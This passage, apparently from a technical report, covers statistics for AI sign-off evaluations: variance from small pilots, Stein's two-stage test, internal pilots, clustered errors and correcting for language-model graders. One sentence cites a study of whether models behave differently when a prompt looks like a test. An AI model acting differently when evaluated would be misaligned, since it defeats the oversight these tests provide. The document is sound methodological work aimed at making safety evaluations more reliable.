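Applying a design effect can overstate the variance when models are compared on the same prompts. *Who Gets Named* gave every model the same prompts, so the difference between two models was more precise than the design effect of 5.90 would imply. Correcting for it would have widened the error bars when they should have become narrower.

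The study also describes a subtler problem in comparisons between two sets of prompts. If an analyst estimates the correlation from both sets together, the estimate treats the difference between the sets as random variation between prompts. In one comparison between languages, this raised the estimated design effect from 3.83 to 5.35, making the standard error 18% too large. The bias is worst when the difference between the sets is large, which is when the evaluator most needs to detect that difference.

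Overestimating the standard error is safer than underestimating it only if the test presumes that the model is dangerous. A "no detected harm" rule holds a model back only if its measured rate is significantly above the limit, so the cut-off is above the limit. A larger standard error raises the cut-off further, and more of the dangerous models pass. A regulator who asks for "conservative" error bars should therefore check whether the test presumes that the model is dangerous or safe.

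### Small pilots

Evaluators often estimate the variance from a pilot, a small trial before the main test. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and settings, and the standard deviation of the score over ten runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The number of runs a comparison needs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so an evaluator who plans for 0.7 when the true value is 1.8 needs (1.8/0.7)², or about 6.6, times as many runs as planned.

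According to their formula, detecting a 1-point difference between two agents with 80% power takes 8 runs per agent if the standard deviation is 0.7 and 51 if it is 1.8. If the true standard deviation is 1.8 and each agent gets only 8 runs, an analysis that uses the correct value has about 20% power. An analysis that uses 0.7 instead would show a significant difference between two identical agents 45% of the time. Someone could easily confuse the two standard deviations, since both come from the same model, Qwen3-32B, run in different scaffolds and at different temperatures.

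Some of the spread between 0.7 and 1.8 is probably chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For $n$ independent observations from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the estimate $\hat\sigma$ satisfies

$$\frac{(n-1)\hat\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} \sim \chi^2_{n-1}$$

where the right-hand side is the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For $n$ = 10, 95% of this distribution lies between 2.70 and 19.02. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation therefore runs from √(9/19.02), or 0.69, to √(9/2.70), or 1.83, times the estimate.

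| Observations in the pilot | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Required sample size, as a multiple of the planned one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.63 to 1.8 |
| 70 | 0.86 to 1.20 | 0.74 to 1.4 |

Even if all twelve combinations had the same true standard deviation, the highest of the twelve estimates would typically be about 2.2 times the lowest. The observed ratio was 2.6. An evaluator who picked the lowest published estimate, perhaps because it made the test affordable, would be planning with a figure that was low partly by chance.

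Small pilots also underestimate the standard deviation more often than they overestimate it, because the chi-squared distribution is skewed. The estimate is too low in 56% of pilots with ten observations and in 59% of those with five. In *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014) simulated 10,000 pilots of each size for two-group clinical trials. The average bias was negligible above 50 patients in total, but the estimates still varied considerably. They recommend at least 70 patients, beyond which adding ten more narrows the confidence interval by less than 10%.

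If an evaluator plans for 80% power using a variance estimate from ten observations, the true power will be below 60% about one time in five, and above 90% about as often. Planning for higher power gives some protection. In simulations by Teare and colleagues, more than three quarters of trials planned for 90% power from a pilot of 20 patients had a true power of at least 80%. Evaluators can also use an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate, as *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* describes.

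The number of observations is easy to overstate when prompts come in families. A pilot with ten families of 25 prompts produces 250 results, but the standard error of the score depends on how much the ten family averages differ. If these averages are roughly normally distributed, the row for 10 observations gives the uncertainty.

### Student's t distribution

Estimating the standard deviation from a few runs causes the same problem. Suppose an evaluator runs a whole test five times and places the cut-off 1.645 estimated standard errors below the limit. The variance estimate is unbiased, but when it happens to be too low, the cut-off is too close to the limit. These underestimates add more false passes than overestimates remove, so a model at the limit passes 8.8% of the time instead of 5%.

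Student's t distribution describes how far an average lies from the true value, measured in estimated standard errors. It has heavier tails than the normal distribution because the estimated standard error varies from sample to sample. Replacing 1.645 with the corresponding t value for $n-1$ degrees of freedom brings the false-pass rate back to exactly 5% if the scores are normal and independent.

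| Runs | False passes at the limit with 1.645 | Multiplier from the t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.1% | 2.920 |
| 5 | 8.8% | 2.132 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 1.833 |
| 30 | 5.5% | 1.699 |

The correction reduces power. If the evaluator planned for 80% power as though the standard deviation were known, and guessed it correctly, a five-run test with the t cut-off has only about 65% power. The formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use treats the standard deviation as known, so it overstates the power of their smallest designs. For example, by this formula one run per agent is enough to detect a 5-point difference if the standard deviation is 0.7. But one run per agent provides no estimate of the standard deviation, so the conclusion would depend entirely on the assumed 0.7.

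Whether scores are close enough to normal depends on the evaluation. Bjarnason and colleagues checked their twelve sets of ten scores with the Shapiro–Wilk test, and eleven showed no significant departure from normality. One rejection in twelve could easily occur by chance at the 5% level, but they caution that ten scores are too few to confirm normality. Each score was an average over 500 tasks, with success rates well away from zero, which makes normality more plausible. In a test for a rare harm, however, if all five runs produce the same number of failures, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and no multiplier can move the cut-off away from the limit.

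The t distribution also can't correct for variance that doesn't appear between runs, such as the variance from the choice of items. Suppose a regulator set an upper limit on an agent's success rate on software problems in general, and an evaluator averaged the ten runs of DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold. By the earlier estimate, the standard error calculated from the spread between runs would be 0.5 points when the true one is 1.6, so $R$ is about 3.3. The false-pass rate at the limit would be 31% with the normal cut-off and 30% with the t cut-off.

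*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, says that clustered standard errors also tend to be too low when there are few clusters, and cites earlier statistical work that recommends about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, it puts the true error rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12%. The chat model's test has 16 families, which is within that range. An evaluator who replaced the naive standard error with a clustered one would avoid most of the 19% false-pass rate but might still not get down to 5%.

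### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have to state the standard deviation they assumed when planning a trial, so reviewers can compare it with the one in the results. In *Underpowering in randomized trials reporting a sample size calculation*, Vickers (2003) compared the two for recent trials with continuous outcomes in four major medical journals. The observed standard deviation was larger than the assumed one for 80% of endpoints, and about a quarter of the trials would have needed five times as many patients as planned. That corresponds to an $R$ of √5, or about 2.2. A trial planned for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test would then have only about 24% power.

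Small pilots alone can't explain the 80%, since even a pilot of five patients underestimates the standard deviation only 59% of the time. Vickers suggests that researchers don't appreciate that a sample's standard deviation is itself random and does not transfer easily from one population to another. In a children's trial described in *Pitfalls in the design and analysis of paediatric clinical trials*, for example, the planners assumed that time on a ventilator had a standard deviation of 2 days, although an earlier trial in a single hospital had found 2.9 to 4.2 days. They planned for 60 patients but would have needed 392 with the variance they eventually observed. According to the article, doctors largely decide how long a patient stays on a ventilator, so the outcome varies more when several hospitals with different routines take part.

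Later reviews did not find the same bias. Charles, Giraudeau and colleagues, in *Reporting of sample size calculation in randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 215 trials published in 2005 and 2006. Assumptions about the control group, which included event rates as well as standard deviations, were too high about as often as too low. But the errors exceeded 30% in 45 of the 145 trials with enough data to compare. Raittio and Reito (2020), in *Assessing variability and uncertainty in orthopedic randomized controlled trials*, calculated the ratio $R$ of observed to assumed standard deviation for 62 trials. The median was 1.00, and the middle half ran from 0.76 to 1.32, so a quarter of the trials had an $R$ of at least 1.32. When $R$ is 1.32, a trial planned for 80% power has about 56% power.

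(In *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, 40 of 50 trials had assumed a larger standardised effect than they observed. This measure divides the effect by the standard deviation, so it doesn't show which of the two the planners got wrong.)

Errors that average out to zero still leave many trials underpowered. Tavernier and Giraudeau (2015), in *Sample Size Calculation*, fitted a distribution to the errors in 21 standard deviations from the review by Charles and colleagues and drew 10,000 errors from it. Of the simulated trials planned for 80% power, 23% had a true power below 60% and 41% had one above 90%. They also give a real example with an $R$ of 1.5. A diet trial assumed a standard deviation of 0.52 and observed 0.78, which reduced its power from 80% to 45%. (The table at the start of this section gives 51% because it uses a one-sided test.)

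The 80% figure from Vickers is a warning for AI evaluations rather than an estimate, because most sign-off tests count failures, and the standard deviation of a single pass/fail result follows from the true rate. Tavernier and Giraudeau accordingly found little trouble with yes/no outcomes, for which none of the simulated trials had a power below 60%. Unlike their patients, however, prompts from one template are not independent, so the uncertain quantity in a pass/fail evaluation is usually the design effect, which can produce an $R$ well beyond what the medical reviews typically found. Vickers's point about populations also applies to AI evaluations, since a design effect or run-to-run variance measured with one scaffold, temperature or set of prompts may not hold for another.

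AI evaluators can usually repeat a test more cheaply than doctors can repeat a trial, but they are more likely to carry a wrong variance into the final analysis. A clinical trial normally calculates its final standard error from the patients' own results, so a wrong assumption in planning reduces power but doesn't raise the false-positive rate. An evaluator who plans with $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ will often use the same formula in the analysis, which then misses the correlation however much data they collect. Outsiders can't easily correct the mistake either, because none of the nine public documents that Kaur reviewed reported how strongly the results were correlated, which readers need to calculate $R$.

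## Designs that allow for an unknown variance

An evaluator can guard against these errors without knowing the variance in advance, but doing so takes more data. Methods that assume less about the scores generally need more.

### Planning with an upper limit for the variance

The simplest precaution is to assume that the pilot underestimated the variance. Browne (1995), in *On the use of a pilot sample for sample size determination*, proposed calculating the sample size from an upper confidence limit for the standard deviation instead of the pilot's estimate. In his simulations, an 80% limit gave a large enough sample after at least 80% of pilots. Using the estimate itself gives a large enough sample after only 44% of ten-run pilots.

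For a pilot with $k$ degrees of freedom and an estimated variance of $s^2$, the 80% upper limit is

$$s^2_{\text{upper}} = \frac{k}{\chi^2_{0.2,k}}\,s^2$$

where $\chi^2_{0.2,k}$ is the value that a chi-squared variable falls below 20% of the time. Ten runs have nine degrees of freedom, for which this value is 5.38, so the variance and the required sample size both grow by a factor of 1.67. For a 95% limit, the factor is 2.71. Suppose a ten-run pilot gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the evaluator wants to detect a 2-point difference between two agents with 80% power. The pilot's estimate leads to nine runs per agent, the 80% limit to 15 and the 95% limit to 24. Browne recommended the 80% limit, according to *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*.

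A larger pilot reduces the number of extra patients the main trial needs, but the pilot itself uses more. With a pilot of 70 patients in two groups, using the 80% upper confidence limit for the variance adds only 17% to the main trial. Kieser and Wassmer found that a pilot of 20 to 40 patients minimises the combined size of both studies when the main trial needs 80 to 250. Evaluators who want 80% power only on average over all possible pilots need about 10% more data than the standard formula gives after a pilot of 20 patients, compared with 40% more under Browne's rule.

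Knopov and Shvai (2026) tried the rule on AI training runs in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. They drew networks from a public collection of 1,000 small image-recognition networks that differ only in their random seed, and treated them as the products of two training methods. The true difference between the methods was therefore zero, and a test designed for 80% power should have certified them as equivalent 80% of the time. In each of 5,000 repetitions, a pilot of five runs per method determined how many fresh runs to use.

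| Planning rule | Certified, margin of 1.73 points | Average total runs | Certified, margin of 1 point | Average total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance already known | 79% | 24 | 80% | 66 |
| Pilot's estimate | 66% | 34 | 60% | 77 |
| Upper 80% limit | 80% | 50 | 78% | 121 |

The upper limit recovered nearly all the lost power but required about 50% more runs. It would have done better with normally distributed scores, where it gave a power of 88% to 89%. A few seeds produced much worse networks than the rest, and 60% of the pilots contained none of the worst 5% of networks. As a result, the upper limit exceeded the true variance after only 61% of pilots instead of 80%. An AI agent that usually works but occasionally gets stuck for a whole run would cause the same problem.

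Browne's rule protects only the power. The false-pass rate still depends on the standard error used in the final analysis.

### Stein's two-stage test

No single sample size can be right for every possible variance. The textbook *Sequential Statistics* states that when the variance is unknown, no procedure with a fixed sample size can guarantee both the width and the coverage of a confidence interval for a normal mean. In 1945, the statistician Charles Stein solved this problem by splitting the sample in two. He used the first part to estimate the variance, and used that estimate to set the size of the second part.

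Suppose that the scores are independent and normally distributed, and that the first sample has $n_0$ of them with an estimated standard deviation of $s$. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the limit and the target value. The total sample size is

$$N = \max\left(n_0,\ \left\lceil\frac{(t_a+t_b)^2 s^2}{\delta^2}\right\rceil\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The multipliers $t_a$ and $t_b$ replace the 1.645 and 0.842 of the earlier sample-size formula and come from the t distribution with $n_0-1$ degrees of freedom. After the second sample, the model passes if the average of all $N$ scores is below

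$$c = \text{limit} - t_a\frac{s}{\sqrt N}$$

The average uses both samples, but $s$ is still the estimate from the first.

The guarantee depends on a special property of the normal distribution, that a sample's standard deviation is independent of its average. A wide spread in the first sample therefore doesn't indicate whether its average is too high or too low. Since $N$ depends on the data only through $s$, the average of all $N$ scores has variance $\sigma^2/N$ around the true score, whatever the value of $s$. The average minus the true score, divided by $s/\sqrt N$, therefore follows the t distribution exactly. A model at the limit passes if this ratio is below $-t_a$, which happens 5% of the time. The formula for $N$ also puts the cut-off at least $t_b\,s/\sqrt N$ above the target, so a model at the target passes at least 80% of the time. Neither step requires knowing the true standard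 deviation.

Both rates are averages over all the first samples that the evaluator might have drawn. The false-pass rate is above 5% after an unusually low $s$ and below 5% after a high one, but the evaluator can't tell which has happened.

Stein's test needs more data than a test with a known variance because $t_a$ and $t_b$ are larger than the normal multipliers. It requires 53% more observations with a first sample of five, 19% more with ten, and 5% more with 30. In *On the Cost of not Knowing the Variance*, Simons (1968) proved that there is a procedure for fixed-width intervals whose expected sample size exceeds the size needed with a known variance by a bounded number of observations, however large the variance. Stein's 19%, by contrast, would be three extra observations in a test that needs 16 and about 190 in one that needs 1,000. Stein's test also wastes information by not using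 the second sample to estimate the variance.

### An agent evaluation from first sample to verdict

Suppose a regulator will clear an agent only if it can complete less than 40% of the tasks in a class of simulated cyberattacks. The evaluation should have a 5% chance of passing an agent whose true completion rate is 40%, and an 80% chance of passing one whose true rate is 35%. Many tasks come from the same templates, and nobody knows how strongly their results are correlated.

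The evaluator divides the test into batches, each with 50 new tasks from ten new templates and its own random seed. The percentage of tasks completed in a batch counts as one observation. Correlation between the tasks in a batch then does no harm, because it makes the batch scores more spread out and so raises $s$. (Reusing the same tasks in every batch would leave out the variance between tasks.)

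The first ten batches score 36, 28, 44, 32, 24, 40, 34, 50, 30 and 38%. Their average is 35.6% and their standard deviation is 7.76 points, compared with about 6.8 if the tasks were independent. For nine degrees of freedom, $t_a$ is 1.833 and $t_b$ is 0.883, so

$$\frac{(1.833+0.883)^2\times 7.76^2}{5^2} = 17.8$$

and the evaluator needs 18 batches in total. The other eight score 30, 38, 26, 34, 42, 28, 36 and 32%. The average of all 18 is 34.6%, and the cut-off is 40 − 1.833 × 7.76/√18, or 36.6%. The agent passes.

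The last eight scores happened to be closer together than the first ten. The standard deviation of all 18 is 6.7 points, so the cut-off in an ordinary t-test would have been 37.2%. An agent with an average of 37% would have passed the ordinary test but failed Stein's.

The main practical difficulty is that the evaluator doesn't know beforehand how large the test will be. If the true standard deviation is 8 points, the test needs about 20 batches on average but can easily need anywhere from 10 to 40, or 500 to 2,000 tasks. Someone has to write the extra tasks before the test begins, or at least without looking at the results.

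Stein's test is also unsuitable for rare failures. If the first sample contains no failures, $s$ is zero, so the cut-off equals the limit and the formula gives a second sample size of zero. The exact binomial methods described earlier avoid this problem if the trials are independent.

### Internal pilots

Medical statisticians also disliked leaving the later data out of the variance estimate. In 1990, Janet Wittes and Erica Brittain proposed the internal pilot, in which the first part of the main trial also serves as a pilot. Partway through, the investigators re-estimate quantities such as the variance and recalculate the sample size. The final analysis uses all the data as if the sample size had been fixed from the start.

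This makes the ordinary t-test slightly too lenient. If the first variance estimate is too low, the evaluator collects few further observations to correct it, but if it is too high, the evaluator collects many. The final estimate is therefore too low on average. Wittes, Schabenberger and colleagues, in *Internal pilot studies I*, calculated how the resulting error rate depends on when the recalculation takes place and how wrong the original guess was. For the agent evaluation with a true standard deviation of 8 points, an agent at the limit passes about 6% of the time if the first stage has ten batches, and about 7% if it has five. Both rates are much lower than the 19% false-pass rate from ignoring correlation in the chat model's test.

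An evaluator who needs to keep the type I error rate at or below 5% can use Stein's test or run the final t-test at a stricter level, chosen by simulation so that the worst-case error rate is 5%.

The calculation assumes that the sample size depends only on the spread of the scores. If the evaluator also looks at the average and extends the test when the model is close to passing, the error rate can rise much more, and a different kind of design is necessary. To keep the evaluator from reacting to the average, a separate person can calculate the standard deviation and tell the evaluator only how many more batches to run. The error rate still rises from 5% to 6%, because that increase occurs even when nobody has seen the average.

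The variance of a pass/fail result depends on the true rate, so estimating the variance midway partly reveals the score. It is safer to estimate only the correlation within families midway and to calculate the rest of the variance from the limit and the target. For example, the earlier test with a limit of 20% and a target of 10% needs 83 independent requests. If the first results suggest a correlation of 0.1 in families of ten, the evaluator raises the total to 158 without using the measured rate.

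Blinding works better in a comparison of two models. *Internal pilot studies II*, by Zucker, Wittes and colleagues, compares methods including Gould and Shih's, which estimates the variance without knowing which result belongs to which group. If the groups do not differ, the spread of the unlabelled results does not indicate which group is ahead, so the false-positive rate hardly rises. However, any real difference between the groups adds to the spread. For two agents with standard deviations of 1.5 points and averages 2 points apart, the unlabelled variance is 3.25 instead of 2.25, so the evaluator would run 44% more repetitions than necessary.

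Small first stages remain a problem because they can give a variance estimate that is too low or too high. *Blinded sample size re-estimation accounting for uncertainty in mid-trial estimation* (2026) describes trials that recalculated their sample size after only 12 and 22 patients, and extends Browne's upper limit to such cases. *A Unified Framework for Robust Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation* (2026) examines estimates that are too high. In resamples of a completed trial that contained some extreme values, two existing estimators gave much larger variances and sample sizes than a robust estimator, which is less sensitive to extreme values, when there were five or ten patients per group. The gap was smaller with 50 per group. In an AI evaluation, the robust estimator saves money if an extreme score comes from a crashed server. But if the agent itself sometimes does extremely well or badly,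 those runs also affect the final average, and a variance estimate that gives them less weight will be too low.

No published AI sign-off evaluation appears to have used Stein's test or an internal pilot. Knopov and Shvai's experiment comes close, but it used a separate pilot on training runs and did not concern safety. They advise keeping the pilot runs out of the final test, because reusing them would create an internal pilot, which would require a separate analysis of its error rate.

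### Bounds for scores between 0 and 1

All of these designs rely on scores being roughly normal. An evaluator can drop that assumption if every score lies between 0 and 1, because this alone limits the variance to at most 1/4. (The extreme case is a score that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time.) Hoeffding's inequality uses only this range and the independence of the scores. For $n$ scores and a false-pass rate of at most 5%, it gives the cut-off

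$$c = \text{limit} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

The margin is the same for every model, however consistent its results are. An empirical Bernstein bound makes use of consistency by including the observed variance $\hat V$. In the form given by *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), a paper on control systems, the true average is with 95% confidence at most

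$$\bar x + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln 40}{n}} + \frac{7\ln 40}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\bar x$ is the observed average. The last term pays for the uncertainty about the variance. The table shows how many independent pass/fail results each method needs before a measured failure rate of half the limit is low enough to pass.

| Limit | Measured rate | Normal cut-off | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
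| 20% | 10% | 44 | 150 | 203 |
| 2% | 1% | 531 | 14,979 | about 2,100 |

Hoeffding's inequality does badly in the second row because it allows for a variance of 0.25 when the actual variance is about 0.01. The empirical Bernstein bound does badly on small samples because of its last term, which alone exceeds Hoeffding's whole margin when there are 51 results or fewer. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which compares the two bounds for certifying language model outputs, points out that this term can make the Bernstein bound looser than Hoeffding's even when the variance is low.

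There is little reason to use either bound for independent pass/fail results, because the exact binomial test is just as safe and needs far fewer results. The bounds are more useful for scores that give partial credit. They also work for the averages of independent batches, whatever the correlation within each batch. But with the 18 batches of the agent evaluation, Hoeffding's inequality would put the cut-off at 11.2% instead of 36.6%. Matching the margin of Stein's test would take about 1,330 batches with Hoeffding's inequality, or about 380 with the empirical Bernstein bound.

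*Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of test items needed by choosing them adaptively. The method assumes only bounded scores and independent items. It divides the benchmark into groups within which the model's scores vary little, then draws the next item from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. It stops when the confidence interval is as narrow as the user asked for. On three benchmarks, it needed 60% to 80% of the items to evaluate GPT-4o about as accurately as a full run. These benchmarks measured general ability and were not sign-off tests. The reduction also depends on finding groups of items with similar scores, and there may be few of these when a model fails rarely and unpredictably.

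### Correlated items and few families

An evaluator who has not planned independent batches can still correct for correlation afterwards with the clustered standard error, provided there are enough families to serve as clusters. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that this standard error can be unreliable with fewer than about 20 clusters, though the threshold depends on the correlation and on how equal the clusters are in size. It recommends checking the result with CR2, a bias-corrected version of the standard error, or with the wild cluster bootstrap, which simulates new datasets by randomly flipping the sign of each cluster's deviations.

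*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a pilot study of whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, took a similar precaution. It had 20 clusters of items and said it would treat its cluster-robust analysis as a robustness check until a larger study provided at least 480 items. One of its comparisons, on refusals, had a p-value of 0.050 based on the normal distribution, but a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom would give about 0.065.

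A hierarchical model replaces the correction with an explicit description of how families differ. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues used, the model under test has an overall rate $\theta$, and each family $t$ has its own rate

$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\ d(1-\theta)\big)$$

The number of failures in a family then follows a beta-binomial distribution. A large $d$ means that the families are alike, and the correlation within a family is $1/(d+1)$. The analysis produces a range of plausible values for $\theta$ that accounts for uncertainty about $d$.

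With few families, the data provide little information about $d$, so the prior matters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated their data with $d$ drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which favours a method that assumes the same model. Half of that distribution corresponds to correlations above 0.59. The chat model's correlation of 0.1 corresponds to $d$ = 9, and only about 1 in 8,000 draws would be that high. Used as a prior, the distribution would tend to make the estimated correlation too high in a small test, which would fail too many safe models. A developer could also pick a prior that favours low correlations and passes too many dangerous models, so the regulator should approve the prior before the test.

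Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how quickly these difficulties grow as the number of families shrinks. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark with many variants of each school mathematics problem. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from it, using fewer and fewer templates, and counted how often 95% intervals contained the true score.

| 100 problems drawn from | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
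|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

Resampling whole templates, a bootstrap counterpart of the clustered standard error, helps a great deal but is still inadequate with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories, 40 tasks from two repositories gave 53% coverage, and 40 tasks from a single repository gave 0%. Results from one repository alone cannot show how much repositories differ, however they are analyzed.

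Qiu took the correlation from other data. He multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of a design effect. He estimated that effect from a pilot with different questions or, on SWE-bench, from the public results of ten other systems. When the problems came from few sources, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository. Evaluators who have tested earlier models on the same benchmark can do this using results they already have.

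The correction failed for pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. With ten templates, coverage was only 76%. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities may well prefer such a measure, because an attacker can also try many times. They would then have to validate the correction separately.

Using the correlation from earlier models also assumes that the new model resembles them. On SWE-bench, the typical correlation within a repository was about 0.04, but it ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems. If an evaluator uses the typical value for a test with many repositories and 20 tasks from each, but the new model's correlation is 0.073, the true standard error is almost 20% larger than assumed. A model at the limit then passes about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

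## Graders that make mistakes

Most of the calculations so far assume that the grader labels every output correctly. When there are thousands of outputs to label, the grader is often a language model, which misses some failures and flags some harmless outputs. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The evaluator observes only the flagged rate, which can be well above or below the failure rate, and a larger test doesn't bring the two closer.

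### The converted limit

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 10% on true failures, and the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. Among 1,000 outputs from a model at the limit, the grader flags 90 of the 100 failures and 45 of the 900 harmless outputs, so the flagged rate is 13.5%. In general, a limit of $a$ on true failures becomes a limit on flagged outputs of

$$a' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,a$$

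An evaluator who skips the conversion and compares the flagged rate with 10% will fail many safe models. A model with a true failure rate of 6%, for example, has a flagged rate of 10.1%. The mistake is more dangerous if the grader misses many failures. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 1%, a model at the 10% limit has a flagged rate of only 6.9%. In a test of 10,000 outputs with a cut-off 1.645 standard errors below 10%, a model with a true failure rate of 14% would pass about 80% of the time.

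The same equation, solved for the failure rate, gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on disease screening:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to language-model graders and adds a confidence interval. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags failures and harmless outputs equally often. Dividing by a small J greatly magnifies any error in the numerator.

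### A cut-off that allows for uncertain grader rates

Nobody knows the TPR and FPR exactly. In the test that Feng and colleagues propose, people label a small calibration set, the grader labels the same outputs, and the evaluator estimates both rates from the comparison. The grader then labels a much larger set on its own. The model passes if the flagged rate in the larger set is below

$$c = a' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{a'(1-a')}{n_J}+a^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}+(1-a)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

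Here $n_J$ is the number of outputs that only the grader labels, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of failures and harmless outputs in the calibration set. Suppose the estimates of 90% and 5% come from 50 failures and 150 harmless outputs, and the grader labels 10,000 more.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard error | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate in 10,000 outputs | 0.34 points | 4% |
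| TPR, from 50 failures | 0.42 points | 6% |
| FPR, from 150 harmless outputs | 1.60 points | 90% |
| Total | 1.69 points | 100% |

The cut-off is 13.5 − 1.645 × 1.69, or 10.7%. An evaluator who treats the grader's rates as known would include only the first row and get a cut-off of 12.9%. That cut-off is only a third of a true standard error below the converted limit, so a model at the limit would pass about 37% of the time instead of 5%. The earlier section described this effect of understating the standard error, and here $R$ is about 5.

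Grading more outputs hardly helps, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. With a million graded outputs, the correct cut-off would be 10.8%. Doubling the human labels would raise it to 11.5%.

### Experiments, and when human labels alone do better

Feng and colleagues tried the test on three public datasets with human labels. On Jigsaw (online comments) and Hate Speech (tweets), they evaluated two small language models that classified each text, and a wrong classification counted as a failure. On SafeRLHF, they evaluated Alpaca-7B, and an unsafe answer counted as a failure. Four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters served as graders. Each evaluated model's true failure rate was fixed, so the experiments varied the limit from 1% to 99% and counted wrong verdicts in 1,000 trials, each with newly drawn samples.

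Feng and colleagues report that the false-pass rate stayed within the intended 5%. With capable graders, the test failed far fewer safe models than a test that used only the human labels, but with weak graders it could do worse. Most results are shown as curves. In a simulation with 100 human labels, 10,000 graded outputs and a TPR of 95%, the advantage over human labels alone was large when the FPR was 5% and had disappeared by 50%. A version of the test given the grader's true rates did better than every practical method, a difference they call the "Oracle Gap".

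In one of the trials that went wrong, on Hate Speech, the model's true error rate was 41% and the limit was 30%. The calibration set had 25 tweets, and by chance the grader wrongly flagged 9 of the 17 correct classifications in it. The converted limit was therefore 67%, and the model passed with a flagged rate of 45%. The 25 human labels alone would have led to the right verdict.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the grader is worth using. For a safe model with true failure rate $p$ and large samples, their test has more power than the human labels alone only if

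$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2 > \frac{a^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{p}+(1-a)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-p}}{p(1-p)}$$

The grader in the worked case does not meet this condition, even though it looks good. At a limit of 10% and a true rate of 5%, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 1.23. With the same TPR, the FPR would have to be below about 2.2% to meet it. An evaluator with this grader would do better to use the human labels alone, provided they come from a random sample of the model's outputs.

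### Prediction-powered inference

The test wastes information because it uses the human labels only to measure the grader and ignores how many failures people found. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the grader to adjust it:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human failure rate} + \lambda\,(\text{flagged rate in the large set} - \text{flagged rate in the human-labelled set})$$

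Suppose people find 9 failures in 200 outputs, or 4.5%. The grader flags 8.5% of the same 200 outputs and 9.3% of the 10,000 others. The human-labelled sample therefore seems to contain slightly fewer failures than usual, so the adjustment raises the estimate. The original PPI uses a weight $\lambda$ of 1, which gives 5.3%. PPI++, a refinement, uses the weight that minimises the variance, here about 0.47, which gives 4.9%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the method as a way to correct statistically for graders' bias, given that graders are biased.

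The next table compares the methods for a limit of 10% and the same grader. It assumes 200 human labels on a random sample of the model's outputs and 10,000 outputs labelled only by the grader. The figures are normal approximations, and each cut-off is based on the standard error at the limit.

| Method | Pass probability at a true rate of 5% | Highest true rate that passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
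| Human labels alone | 84% | 5.2% |
| Feng and colleagues | 79% | 4.9% |
| PPI | 92% | 5.9% |
| PPI++ | 99% | 6.6% |
| Grader's rates known exactly | over 99.9% | 9.0% |

The experiments by Feng and colleagues point the same way, since PPI methods usually had more power than their own test, especially with poor graders. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Feng and colleagues defend their test on the grounds that PPI treats the grader as a black box, whereas theirs shows the TPR and FPR and so helps evaluators choose a grader. But an evaluator can calculate both rates from the same human labels and still use PPI++ for the verdict. (Choosing the grader on those labels and then reusing them for the test raises the false-pass rate, so Feng and colleagues recommend a separate set for the choice.)

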